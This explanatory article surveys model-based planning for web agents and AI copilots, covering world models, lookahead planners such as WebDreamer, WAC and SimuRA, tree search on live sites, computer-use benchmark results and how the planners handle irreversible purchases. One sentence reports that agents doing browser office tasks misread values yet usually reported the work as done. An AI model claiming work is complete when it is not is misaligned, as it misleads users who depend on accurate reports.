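# Model-based planning for web agents and AI copilots

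## Web agents, copilots and world models

A web agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by operating websites. It reads a page, clicks or types something, and reads the result. Web agents are one kind of computer-use agent, an AI system that operates programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A copilot is an AI assistant that acts inside a user's own software, such as an office program, business system or code editor. These systems usually run on a large language model, and many choose each action based on the current screen.

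In model-based planning, a world model predicts the results of several possible actions before the agent acts, and the agent uses those predictions to choose one. The idea is old in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, but its use on websites and in office software is only a few years old. It is not obvious that the method is worthwhile there, because every prediction takes time and computing power, and a wrong one can lead the agent to reject an action that would have worked.

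### Buying a disk

Suppose a user asks a web agent to buy the cheapest 512 GB disk on a shopping site. The agent starts on the home page, which it observes as a screenshot, as text with the page's buttons and fields, or as both. It types "512 GB disk" into the search box and presses Enter. Its next observation is the page of results, which it sorts by price. The first result is a memory card, so the agent opens the second, a disk for $31, and finds a $9 delivery charge that the results page did not show. The next disk costs $36, and the agent has to open its product page to find out that delivery is free. It adds that disk to the cart, goes to the checkout and reaches a button labelled "Place order".

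A mistake in most of those steps does almost no harm, but the last step spends the user's money. The agent also never saw everything that mattered, because the stock count, the delivery rules and perhaps a forgotten item from last week's cart are stored on the site's servers.

Researchers describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action: once the description of the present is complete, nothing earlier matters. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, write the process as

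E = (X, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ)

In the disk task the seven parts are these:

- **X, the states.** A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Here it includes the page in the browser, the cart, the user's account, the stock and the pricing rules.
- **A, the actions.** Clicking, typing, scrolling, pressing the back button, reporting that the job is done.
- **Ω, the observations.** Everything the agent could receive as input, such as pixels or page text.
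- **T, the transition function.** T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that state x′ follows when the agent takes action a in state x. After a click on "Add to cart", the likely next state has one more item in the cart. A less likely one has an "out of stock" message.
- **O, the observation function.** O(o | x) is the probability of receiving observation o in state x. It links the hidden state to the visible page.
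- **R, the reward.** A score for how things turn out. In the simplest version it is 1 if the right disk is on its way and 0 otherwise.
- **γ, the discount factor.** A number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With a single reward at the end, it amounts to a mild preference for short routes.

In a partially observable environment, the agent never sees the state directly, as World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) puts it. It has to keep an estimate of the state, called a belief, and update it as observations come in. If a banner three pages ago offered free delivery on orders above $35, the offer belongs in the belief even though the current page does not mention it. In an agent built on a language model, the belief is mostly the text of the session so far, plus any notes the agent has kept.

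### The world model as a stand-in for the transition function

The true transition function consists of the site's code and databases, together with everyone else who is shopping there. The agent has no copy of it. A world model is an approximation: a model that takes the present state and an action and predicts the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, write this as

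ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state as far as the agent can see it, aₜ is a candidate action, and the hat on ŝₜ₊₁ marks a prediction. The small print is in "as far as the agent can see it". If the product page looks the same whether one disk is left or none, no model that reads only the page can tell which result will follow the click. It can be right about how shops work and still be wrong about this one.

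The formula doesn't include a reward or a choice of action. For this reason, Chu and colleagues separate the world model from the planner, and they note that a weather emulator can be a world model without a planner. A web agent can therefore fail because its world model predicts the wrong page or because the agent misjudges a correctly predicted page.

To look further ahead, the planner feeds each predicted state back into the model with the next action. The sequence of actions and predicted states is a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. Chu and colleagues stress that good one-step predictions do not guarantee good rollouts. For a model to support planning, they require its rollouts to stay usable over their whole length, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the rules of the domain. The second requirement is easy to overlook because a model that predicts a plausible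 product page after every click may look realistic, even though it is useless for choosing between clicks.

Software is easier to model than the physical world in one respect, because its transitions are largely deterministic and a developer with access to the program can run it and compare the result with the prediction. But programs are difficult to model because they branch heavily, through error codes, permission checks and edge cases, as Chu and colleagues also note.

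"World model" has other uses, and some of the best-known products under that name are video generators. World Labs calls those renderers because they output pixels for people to look at. For planning, a model mainly needs to predict transitions, meaning how each action changes the state.

### Three ways to act

Put the agent back on the results page, with two disks that might be the cheapest.

A reactive agent picks its next action from its current observation, without a separate simulation step. When shopping for a disk, for example, it might open the page for the one with the lower list price or add that disk to the cart. This takes little compute, often one language model call per step, and on an ordinary shopping site the choice will often be right.

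A searching agent tries each option on the site before choosing. It opens the first disk, goes to the checkout to see the total, goes back, does the same with the second, and continues with the better option. A major advantage is that every observation is real. Researchers have built web agents that search a tree of attempted actions in this way, and the method suits a test site that they can reset at will.

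On the live web, an agent often cannot return to an earlier state, because the back button changes the page in the browser but not what the site's servers have recorded. The first disk is still in the cart. A one-time discount code may be gone, the session may have expired, and another customer may have bought the last unit. The agent can start again from the home page and repeat its steps, but this is slow and doesn't undo the changes on the servers. Some actions are irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot undo their effects at all. For example, if the agent presses "Place order" on both disks to compare the final bills, it buys both.

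*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), from groups at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, lists more general problems with trial and error in real environments. It is expensive, mistakes are hard to undo (a web agent may wrongly submit, delete or send something), feedback arrives only after the action, and it is hard to make a thousand copies of an online service and a user's account to experiment on.

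The remaining option is to simulate first, which researchers call lookahead. One model, the proposer, suggests a few candidate actions, and the world model predicts where each would lead. An evaluator scores the candidates using those predictions. The agent then carries out the best one on the real site, reads the result, and starts over. The cart doesn't change during the simulation. WebDreamer, an early system of this type, used a language model to predict the outcomes. Lookahead requires extra computation. With three candidates and a horizon of two, the agent needs at least six predictions and three scores before a single real click. It also exposes the agent to prediction errors, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that confidently wrong simulators "can be worse than none".

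An agent can use different methods at different steps of a task. Opening a product page takes little effort, so the agent has little reason to predict what is on the page instead of looking. Simulation is most justified when looking takes a lot of effort or would itself change something.

### From Dyna to language models

World Labs traces the idea that minds work this way to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. In machine learning, the usual reference point is Dyna, which Richard Sutton described in 1991. A Dyna agent learns from each real step it takes and also uses that step to improve a model of its environment. Between real steps, it practises on imaginary ones generated by the model.

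David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) took a similar approach to video games, using neural networks. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short list of numbers, a second predicted the next list from the current one and the player's action, and a small controller chose the actions. In one experiment, they trained the controller entirely inside the game predicted by the second network, then had it play the real one.

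Both systems learned their model from the environment in which they would use it. This approach is a poor fit for the web, where an agent may have only one chance to buy from a shop it has never visited. Language models made this less of a problem because their training text already contains a great deal about how shops, forms and menus behave. From 2023 onwards, researchers prompted them directly with a state and an action and asked them to describe what happens next. Li and colleagues find that work on such text-based world models has grown rapidly since 2025.

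### Explicit and implicit world models

If a language model knows enough about shops to serve as a simulator, a reactive agent built on the same model has that knowledge too. Before it clicks, the agent may predict in its reasoning, quite possibly correctly, that sorting by price will bring the cheapest disk to the top.

The useful distinction between explicit world models and implicit knowledge is whether they can be queried. An explicit world model is a component that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted state. A planner can use it to predict the result of an action the agent was unlikely to choose. A developer can store the prediction and compare it with the page that actually followed to measure fidelity, the match between predicted and real states. A safety check can use the prediction to stop the action. Li and colleagues emphasize that text predictions can be read, edited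 and verified. Implicit knowledge doesn't reliably allow any of these uses. It shapes the agent's choice, but the prediction may never appear in the written reasoning, and it tends to cover only the options the agent was already considering.

The same language model can act as a reactive agent under one prompt and as an explicit world model under another. An experiment that compares a simulating agent with a reactive one therefore measures the difference between foresight from deliberate simulation and whatever foresight the reactive agent has without it. The reactive agent's foresight has probably grown as language models have become better at reasoning.

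### Where computer-use agents stand

The standard test of computer-using agents in recent years is OSWorld, a 2024 collection of 369 short tasks on a real desktop. At its launch, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%, according to systems-analysis.ru. XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark, addressed more than 300 faults in July 2025 and released the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026, the top entry in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, had scored 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a general model working without special aids, had scored 86.0%.

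These high scores are for fairly easy tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes typical OSWorld tasks as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. It found that about 15% of the tasks need only a command line, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals rather than only the end result. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

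AI agents appear close to saturating tests of routine office work in a browser. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The best agents scored 98%. They lost points mainly by misreading values on the screen, and usually still reported the work as done.

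Agents do worse on long tasks. In June, XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 workflows that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld. In one, the agent files an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading noisy receipts, and tracing an order through email and bank records, and it must adapt when a new message changes the task halfway through. Workflows average about 27 checkpoints. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent satisfies, while full completion requires all of them. The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows in full, though it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

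Scores have risen a good deal since. The official leaderboard had not changed between June and early September, as Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) notes, so the newer figures come from the developers and from partners in the benchmark. Steel.dev, which collects them, lists these among others:

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
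| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular's own agent |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | Offline subset of the tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none listed | 69.2% | Offline subset; best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August version of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June paper, official settings |

The rows do not support a precise ranking, because the August version changed tasks and grading and several developers ran only part of the set. The gap between the two score columns shows that agents now get most of the way through most workflows but still fail to finish the majority of them. Agents have also become faster. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

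*OSWorld 2.0* analyzes how the June agents failed. They dropped constraints from the user's request, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Clicking and coding were rarely the problem. The agents did worst on tasks that depended on hidden state they had to infer and track. In the terms of the decision process, much of this is a failure of belief about the current state, which comes before any failure of prediction. An agent that has missed a new email starts its simulation from the wrong state, and even a perfect transition function would not correct that error.

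## How a planner simulates actions before taking one

WebDreamer is a useful example because it has all the parts of a lookahead planner and little else. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built it around GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, using different prompts to make the model act as proposer, world model and evaluator. GPT-4o is now a very old model, so WebDreamer's success rates are outdated, but newer web planners still start from its planning loop.

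### The WebDreamer loop

Each step of a task takes four lines:

1. Aₜ = propose(I, oₜ)
2. A′ₜ = filter(Aₜ)
3. aₜ = arg max score(sim(oₜ, a)), over all a in A′ₜ
4. oₜ₊₁ = execute(aₜ)

Here I is the user's instruction, oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and Aₜ is a set of candidate actions. In line 3, the agent simulates every candidate that passed the filter, scores the results, and takes the action with the highest score. Line 4 produces a new observation, and the agent goes back to line 1. It finishes when it picks the action "stop", reaches the step limit, or repeats an action more than three times.

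The proposer receives a screenshot with a number on every clickable element, a text list of the same elements, the page's address and the previous action. Because a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, WebDreamer can get alternatives by sampling the proposer repeatedly and keeping the most frequent actions. It takes this method from *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), which drew 20 answers at each step and kept the top five. The planner cannot choose an action that the proposer never suggests, however good the world model is.

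A fixed number of candidate actions doesn't suit every page, because a search page may offer five sensible actions and a confirmation box only one. The filter, another GPT-4o prompt, therefore removes actions that look irrelevant to the task. Gu and colleagues instruct it to keep any action that might help later, but let it keep only one if that one is clearly best.

The planner then simulates candidate actions. The paper's example, also about buying the cheapest 512 GB disk, starts on a shop's home page with three candidates: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into the search box. GPT-4o predicts in a sentence that clicking "Electronics" will bring up three sub-categories, including "Computers & Accessories". To look two steps ahead, the planner has the language model imagine an action on that predicted page, here a click on "Computers & Accessories". The world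 model then predicts that this click will bring up a list of sub-categories that includes "Data Storage".

The evaluator scores a rollout 1.0 if the predicted state completes the task, 0.5 if it doesn't but the agent is on the right track, and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues also include a warning in the evaluator's prompt that the predictions may be wrong, and that an implausible one probably means failure. The score therefore depends on both progress on the task and how plausible the world model's predictions seem. WebDreamer scores each of several rollouts several times and averages the results.

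In the disk example, "Electronics" wins with a score of 0.8, against 0.4 and 0.1 for the other two candidates. The winning score is oddly high, because an average of 0.8 on this scale requires at least three in five verdicts to be "complete", yet the agent has only simulated opening two menus and has bought nothing. Either the number is only illustrative or GPT-4o scored the action too high.

Averaging several scores per state does improve results, though. Koh and colleagues use the same three-value scale in their search method and tested it on 200 tasks. Their agent completed 24.5% of the tasks without search, 28.5% with search and one score per state, 32.5% with five scores, and 37.0% with twenty. It completed 43.5% when they replaced the evaluator with the benchmark's own answer key, so a better evaluator would have helped further.

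The planner can also simulate stopping to give an answer. In one case that Gu and colleagues describe, a user asked which two types of birds were on the front of a shirt. One candidate action was to answer immediately, and the world model predicted that the answer would be "parrots and palm trees". Palm trees are not birds, so the prediction exposed the mistake, and the agent looked at the shirt more closely instead.

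### A worked example

In an easier version of the disk task, the user only wants the cheapest 512 GB disk, including delivery, added to the cart. The agent is on the results page and has three candidate actions left after filtering. The world model simulates each action four times, one step ahead, and the evaluator scores each simulation once. The scores are invented for this example, but the scale and the averaging are WebDreamer's.

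| Candidate | Scores of the four rollouts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Add the $31 disk to the cart | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 0.625 |
| Open the $31 disk's product page | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open the memory card's product page | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.125 |

The planner mistakenly adds the $31 disk to the cart. Delivery costs $9, bringing the total to $40, while the shop sells another disk for $36 with free delivery. The results page doesn't show delivery charges, so the world model had to estimate them. In two rollouts it predicted free delivery, and the evaluator rated the task complete.

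Opening the product page would have settled the question, but the planner was unlikely to choose that action. Viewing a page cannot complete a purchase, so at a horizon of one the action can score at most 0.5. Any action that appears to complete the task in more than half of its rollouts will score higher. A longer horizon would help in principle, because a rollout could then go from the product page to the better disk and end with the right item in the cart.

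### Model predictive control

The mistake in the example does little harm, because the agent reads the real cart after the click, finds a total of $40, and plans again from there. This pattern, called model predictive control (MPC), comes from control engineering. A controller for a chemical plant, for example, predicts how the plant will respond over the next hour to different valve settings. It picks the best sequence of settings, applies only the first, measures the result, and plans again. The planning horizon moves forward with each step, and the controller discards most of each plan.

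In the first version of *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) contrast model predictive control (MPC) with offline planning, where a program works out the whole sequence of actions before it starts. Offline planning works for a toy problem such as stacking blocks, where every move has a known result, but they consider it hopeless for a website because nobody can predict ten pages of a live shop. MPC needs predictions good enough to choose the next click, and the real page then replaces them.

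The correction comes only after the action, and this limit matters a great deal for web agents. If the agent in the example had pressed "Place order" because of the same wrong guess, it would have discovered the mistake only after placing a $40 order.

Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, is a more elaborate way to plan with a model. It builds a branching tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. Gu and colleagues decided against using it because looking further ahead brought WebDreamer diminishing returns, which suggests GPT-4o was poor at predicting several steps in a row. All the main results in the revised paper use a horizon of one step.

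### Counting the model calls

A reactive agent needs about one model call per action. For WebDreamer the number depends on four settings: the number of candidates k, the rollouts per candidate m, the horizon H, and the scores per rollout n. Every rollout needs H predicted states, H − 1 imagined actions to connect them, and n scores. One real action therefore requires

k × m × (2H − 1 + n)

calls, in addition to those for proposing and filtering. With one score per rollout the numbers come out like this:

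| Candidates | Rollouts each | Horizon | Predicted states | Imagined actions | Scores | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 72 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |

The second row is the worked example. The call counts are for a single click, so a ten-click task with the settings in the last row takes 1,200 calls.

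The number of predictions still grows modestly, because each rollout imagines only one action per predicted page. If the planner considered every option on every predicted page, the number would grow exponentially with the horizon. With five options per page and a horizon of three, it would have to predict 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 pages, even if it predicted each page only once.

Rollouts for different candidates are independent, so a developer can run them in parallel, and the user waits only about as long as the slowest one takes. Extra candidates and samples therefore mostly add computation. The steps within a rollout have to run in order, so a longer horizon makes the user wait longer.

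### Tree search on the real site

The main alternative to simulation is to try the actions on the actual site. Koh and colleagues did this with best-first search. Their agent keeps a list, called the frontier, of states it has reached but not yet explored, and always continues from the one with the highest score. It judges that state, gets up to five next actions from the proposer, carries out each one on the site, and adds the resulting pages to the frontier. It stops when a state looks like a finished task or after it has examined 20 states, then goes to the best state it found. The search can go at most five actions deep.

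To try a second branch, the agent has to get back to where the branches split. The browser's back button isn't reliable enough, since it can lose the scroll position or text the agent has typed. Koh and colleagues instead store the list of actions that led to each state. To return to a page four clicks deep, their system resets the entire website to its starting condition and replays the four clicks.

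The researchers could reset the test sites and replay actions because the sites were copies on their own machines. They couldn't reset a live site such as Amazon, so a replay there would start from whatever state earlier attempts had left on the servers.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest a classifier that recognizes destructive actions so that the search never tries them. The search would be safer, but it couldn't explore what happens after the agent clicks a purchase button, which is where a prediction would be most useful. They also propose using a world model. Search is easier, they point out, in programming or in Excel, where an agent can undo its actions or work on a version it can restore. Many copilots work in such programs, so the case against tree search is weaker for them than for web agents.

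### The GPT-4o results

Gu and colleagues compared the three kinds of agent on three benchmarks. They used 233 human-verified tasks from VisualWebArena, which runs on the researchers' own copies of a classifieds site, a shop and a Reddit-like forum. The other two benchmarks use real websites, so tree search could not be tested on them. The researchers took 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, graded by an automatic judge whose verdicts match human ones 85% of the time. Mind2Web-Live has 104 tasks, and an agent passes one only if it completes all the key intermediate steps.

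| Success rate with GPT-4o | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0% | 37.0% | not possible |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2% | 25.0% | not possible |

WebDreamer beat the reactive agent on all three benchmarks, but these are small tests. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is five tasks, which luck could explain. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer solved 14 more tasks than the reactive agent but six fewer than tree search. (A second table in the paper lists WebDreamer at 23.2% there, a difference of one task.) The gain of 11 tasks on Online-Mind2Web is the most encouraging result, because a planner would have to work on real websites. Dreamer-7B, a much smaller world model that Gu and colleagues trained, came within two points of GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

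The timings separate the methods more clearly. These are seconds per task on VisualWebArena:

| Site | Reactive | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 68.3 | 183.6 | 749.2 |
| Reddit | 83.5 | 233.7 | 972.1 |
| Shopping | 87.7 | 179.4 | 785.7 |

WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the reactive agent, and tree search took more than four times as long as WebDreamer. On the shopping site, both the reactive agent and WebDreamer needed 4.5 real actions per task on average, so simulation added about 20 seconds to each action. Tree search needed 11.4 actions there because it also carried out actions that it later abandoned. WebDreamer was a good alternative to tree search, but it was hardly ready to be a product, because it took about two minutes longer per task than the reactive agent and still failed on three tasks out of four.

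### WAC: using the prediction to correct the action

WebDreamer always executes its highest-scoring candidate action, even when all the candidates are bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WAC, an agent designed for this situation.

WAC begins like WebDreamer, by proposing, filtering and simulating candidate actions one step ahead. The evaluator then scores each predicted outcome 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives a written reason. If the highest-scoring action reaches a threshold, the agent takes it. Otherwise, WAC passes the rejected actions and the reasons back to the proposer, which suggests new ones. WAC adds these to the best of the old candidates and runs the simulation again.

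In the worked example, the evaluator might reject adding the $31 disk to the cart because the delivery charge is unknown. The proposer could then use that reason to suggest opening the product page, even if that action was not on the original list. A planner that only ranks its candidates uses predictions to judge actions, but not to produce new ones.

WAC can also use the world model before proposing an action. At each step, a router, which is another language model prompt, decides whether the proposer needs help. If so, the world model suggests in words what to do next. Shen and colleagues describe this as a way to overcome the limited knowledge of a single model. But they run each agent on one underlying model without extra training, so the adviser seems to have no more knowledge than the proposer, only a different prompt.

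WAC's correction loop makes a bad action less likely, but it is weaker as a safety device because it always ends in an action. After a fixed number of rounds, WAC carries out the highest-scoring action found so far, even if the score is below the threshold.

Shen and colleagues compared WAC with their own reproductions of WebDreamer and of ReAct, a standard reactive method in which the model writes out some reasoning before each action. The scores are success rates in per cent:

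| Test | Language model | ReAct | WebDreamer | WAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 22.7 | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Qwen3-VL-Plus | 12.7 | 14.7 | 16.0 |
| VisualWebArena, Classifieds only | GLM-4.5V | 21.4 | 33.9 | 37.5 |
| VisualWebArena, Reddit only | GLM-4.6V | 7.9 | 12.7 | 14.3 |

WAC comes first in every row, but by a small margin. Its 1.8-point lead on VisualWebArena amounts to about four tasks. Shen and colleagues added WAC's two new parts to WebDreamer one at a time on the 56 classifieds tasks, and each part increased the number of tasks solved by one.

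WebDreamer's simulation added six points to the overall VisualWebArena score with GPT-4o but made no difference with Qwen3-VL-Plus, a newer model. With GLM-4.5V, it added more than twelve points on the classifieds tasks. The benefit of simulation evidently depends a lot on the model used, so a gain measured with one model is a poor guide to the gain with another.

Shen and colleagues also tested WAC with a single initial proposal instead of several, relying on the correction loop to improve it. This version scored 35.7% on the 56 classifieds tasks, the same as the full version. If the result holds on a larger set of tasks, a planner could save computation by simulating one action, carrying it out if the prediction looks good, and generating alternatives only when it doesn't.

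### SimuRA: simulating intentions

An agent may click on a flight in a list of search results to see the price or to book it. In *SimuRA*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025) use this example to argue that clicks are the wrong unit for planning. Their agent simulates intentions written in ordinary language and works out the clicks afterwards.

At each step, a language model summarizes the page, and the agent adds the summary to a memory of earlier summaries and intentions. The proposer then produces 20 intentions, such as "Select the 'Cheapest' tab", and the agent groups equivalent ones. The world model predicts the next summary for each distinct intention, and the evaluator scores each prediction 20 times. Finally, a separate model called the actor turns the best-scoring intention into a command, such as a click on element 128. Only the actor and the summarizer read the page itself.

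Simulating intentions keeps rollouts short, because one intention can stand for several clicks. The world model also doesn't have to predict advertisements and other details that don't affect the plan. But the prediction applies to the intention, so the actor can still click on the wrong thing. For example, an agent may correctly simulate "look at the fare details" and then press the button that books the flight.

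The repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. If the 20 proposals contain five distinct intentions, a single step needs 20 proposals, five predictions and 100 scores. Deng and colleagues list slowness among the system's limitations.

SimuRA was tested with GPT-4o in late 2024 on three sets of tasks. FlightQA, which the SimuRA paper introduces, has 90 questions that require a search on a live flight site. Fifteen of them set three conditions each, such as the route and the date, and the rest add conditions to these one at a time, up to eight. FanOutQA questions require facts from several web pages. The third set was a sample from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. SimuRA was compared with BrowsingAgent, an open-source web agent, and with a version of SimuRA that acts on the first intention it generates.

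| Test | BrowsingAgent | SimuRA without simulation | SimuRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlightQA, 90 questions | 0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| FanOutQA, 100 questions | 17.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| WebArena, 100 tasks | 12.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The rise from 0% to 32.2% on flight searches, which the paper's abstract leads with, is almost worthless as evidence for planning. BrowsingAgent failed in 93.3% of its runs because of errors in operating the browser, so it rarely got far enough for planning to matter. A fairer comparison is with the version of SimuRA that doesn't simulate, and adding simulation more than doubled that version's success rate. But that version lacks the world model, the 20 proposals and the evaluator, so the gain is the combined effect of all three.

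Much of the improvement seems to come from the agent getting stuck less often. The share of flight searches that ended because the agent had repeated the same action three times in a row fell from 44.4% without simulation to 18.9% with it. On FanOutQA, the full system got more individual facts right, but it answered only four of 100 questions entirely correctly, compared with three without simulation. On WebArena, it completed four more tasks with simulation than without.

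Deng and colleagues noticed that SimuRA's planner did worse on FanOutQA with newer releases of GPT-4o, so they stayed with the May 2024 release. They suspect that further training changed how the model responded to their prompts.

Deng, Hou and colleagues also tried two early reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, as planners without simulation, and these got 1.1% and 3.3% of the flight searches right. On the website for the system, now named *SiRA*, they conclude that more internal reasoning is no substitute for explicit simulation. The results don't really support this, because GPT-4o scored 14.4% when it also planned without simulation. The reasoning models must have had some other problem, perhaps with prompts that suited GPT-4o better.

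### Deciding when to simulate

WebDreamer, WAC and SimuRA run their simulation at every step, even when the right action is obvious. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by SimuRA's lead authors, calls this "prohibitively costly" when the agent doesn't need a new plan. Their system, SR²AM, has a component called a configurator that decides at each turn whether to make a plan, continue with the existing one, or simply act.

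In SR²AM, a single language model decides whether to plan and, if so, describes the current state, the actions it intends to take and the states it expects to follow, all in one stretch of written reasoning. Deng and colleagues taught it this format with about 10,800 examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Web pages were too unpredictable for long plans, so the researchers cut the example plans for web browsing to at most two steps.

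The larger version of SR²AM, with 30 billion parameters, had accuracy competitive with that of models more than twenty times its size. It used between 25.8% and 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than competing agents of similar size. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and they determine most of its running cost. During reinforcement learning, SR²AM's plans became 22.8% longer on average and looked further ahead, while the share of turns on which it planned rose by only two percentage points.

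These savings come from tasks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. SR²AM can search the web, read pages and run Python code, but it doesn't fill in forms or buy anything, so it has never had to decide whether to simulate an order before placing it. Each of its plans follows one course of action, whereas WebDreamer compares the predicted results of several candidates. This makes SR²AM closer to a reactive agent that writes down what it expects. Those expectations are still useful after the action, because the agent has a reason to plan again if the page differs from its prediction.

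## What the world model predicts

WebDreamer, SimuRA and SR²AM predict the next state in words. Other world models predict an image of the next screen, the code for that screen, or a list of numbers that people can't interpret. The choice matters because the evaluator can only assess what the prediction contains.

Suppose the agent in the disk task is on the product page of the $36 disk and clicks "Add to cart". On the real site, the number beside the cart icon goes from 0 to 1 and a message confirms that the disk is in the cart. Nothing else on the page changes. A world model could predict this in at least five forms:

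| Form | Prediction for the click | Keeps | Loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the change | "The cart now holds one item, and a message confirms it." | What the action did | Layout, appearance, anything left unsaid | Lowest of the readable forms |
| Structured page description | Every element of the new page, with its type and text | All text and controls | Appearance, pictures | Thousands of tokens, mostly repeating the old page |
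| Screenshot | A picture of the new page | Layout, colours, photographs | Reliable small text | Often the slowest |
| Code | A web page that a browser turns into a picture | Sharp text, layout | Photographs | Thousands of tokens, plus a moment to draw the page |
| Vector | A list of numbers standing for the new page | Whatever training made useful | Anything a person could check | Very little |

Most research on world models that predict pictures or code concerns phone apps, where an agent can often see only the screen. Researchers also have large collections of recorded Android sessions to learn from. Similar models exist for desktop software, such as the Computer-Using World Model for office programs.

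### A sentence about the change

In *Web Agents with World Models*, presented at ICLR 2025, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models could predict page changes at all. They recorded people's actions on 100 WebArena tasks, then showed a language model a page and the person's action and asked it which of two pages came next. The wrong option was the page from the same session whose text was most similar to the right one's.

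Four models, all now very old, averaged 54.75%, where guessing would score 50%. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People did far better. A model can predict what "Add to cart" does and still fail to spot the difference between two nearly identical lists of page elements, so Chae and colleagues went too far in concluding that these models had no world model. WebDreamer also got useful predictions from GPT-4o by prompting alone.

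In a second test, the language models had to pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the page each action led to. Because those pages were the actual outcomes and not a world model's predictions, the gain shows how much accurate predictions could help.

A world model trained to write out the whole next page can get most of it right by copying the current page, and so learn little about what an action does. Chae and colleagues represented each page as an accessibility tree, a simplified list of its elements that browsers also provide to screen readers. These trees averaged about 4,000 tokens. After a click on "Add to cart", nearly all of those tokens stay the same.

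They therefore trained the model only on what changed. To find the changes automatically, they paired up the elements of the old and new pages with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two lists at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing old element i with new element j is in essence

C(i, j) = wₙ·dₙ + wᵣ·dᵣ + wₗ·|lᵢ − lⱼ|

Here dₙ is 1 if the two elements have different names and 0 if they have the same one, dᵣ does the same for their roles (button, link, text box), and l is an element's location. The three weights w set how much each difference counts. (The paper prints the first two terms with the opposite sense, which works only if their weights are negative.)

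For the click on "Add to cart", the procedure matches the old cart link with the new one, which has the same role and place but now includes "1 item", and lists it as updated. It lists the confirmation message as added because nothing on the old page matches it. It would list an element that had disappeared as deleted, and it leaves out everything else. A language model then describes the listed changes in a sentence or two. If the new page is much longer than the old one, the procedure skips the matching and keeps the whole page.

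For training data, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted 870 invented tasks on the WebArena sites, which produced about 14,000 steps. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, learned to write the description of the change from the user's instruction, the current page and the action. In training it minimized

−log p(description | page, action, instruction)

which means that it learned to give the true description as high a probability as it could.

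The finished agent plans much like WebDreamer, with three candidate actions per step. Its evaluator is also a trained model, which estimates how far along the task would be.

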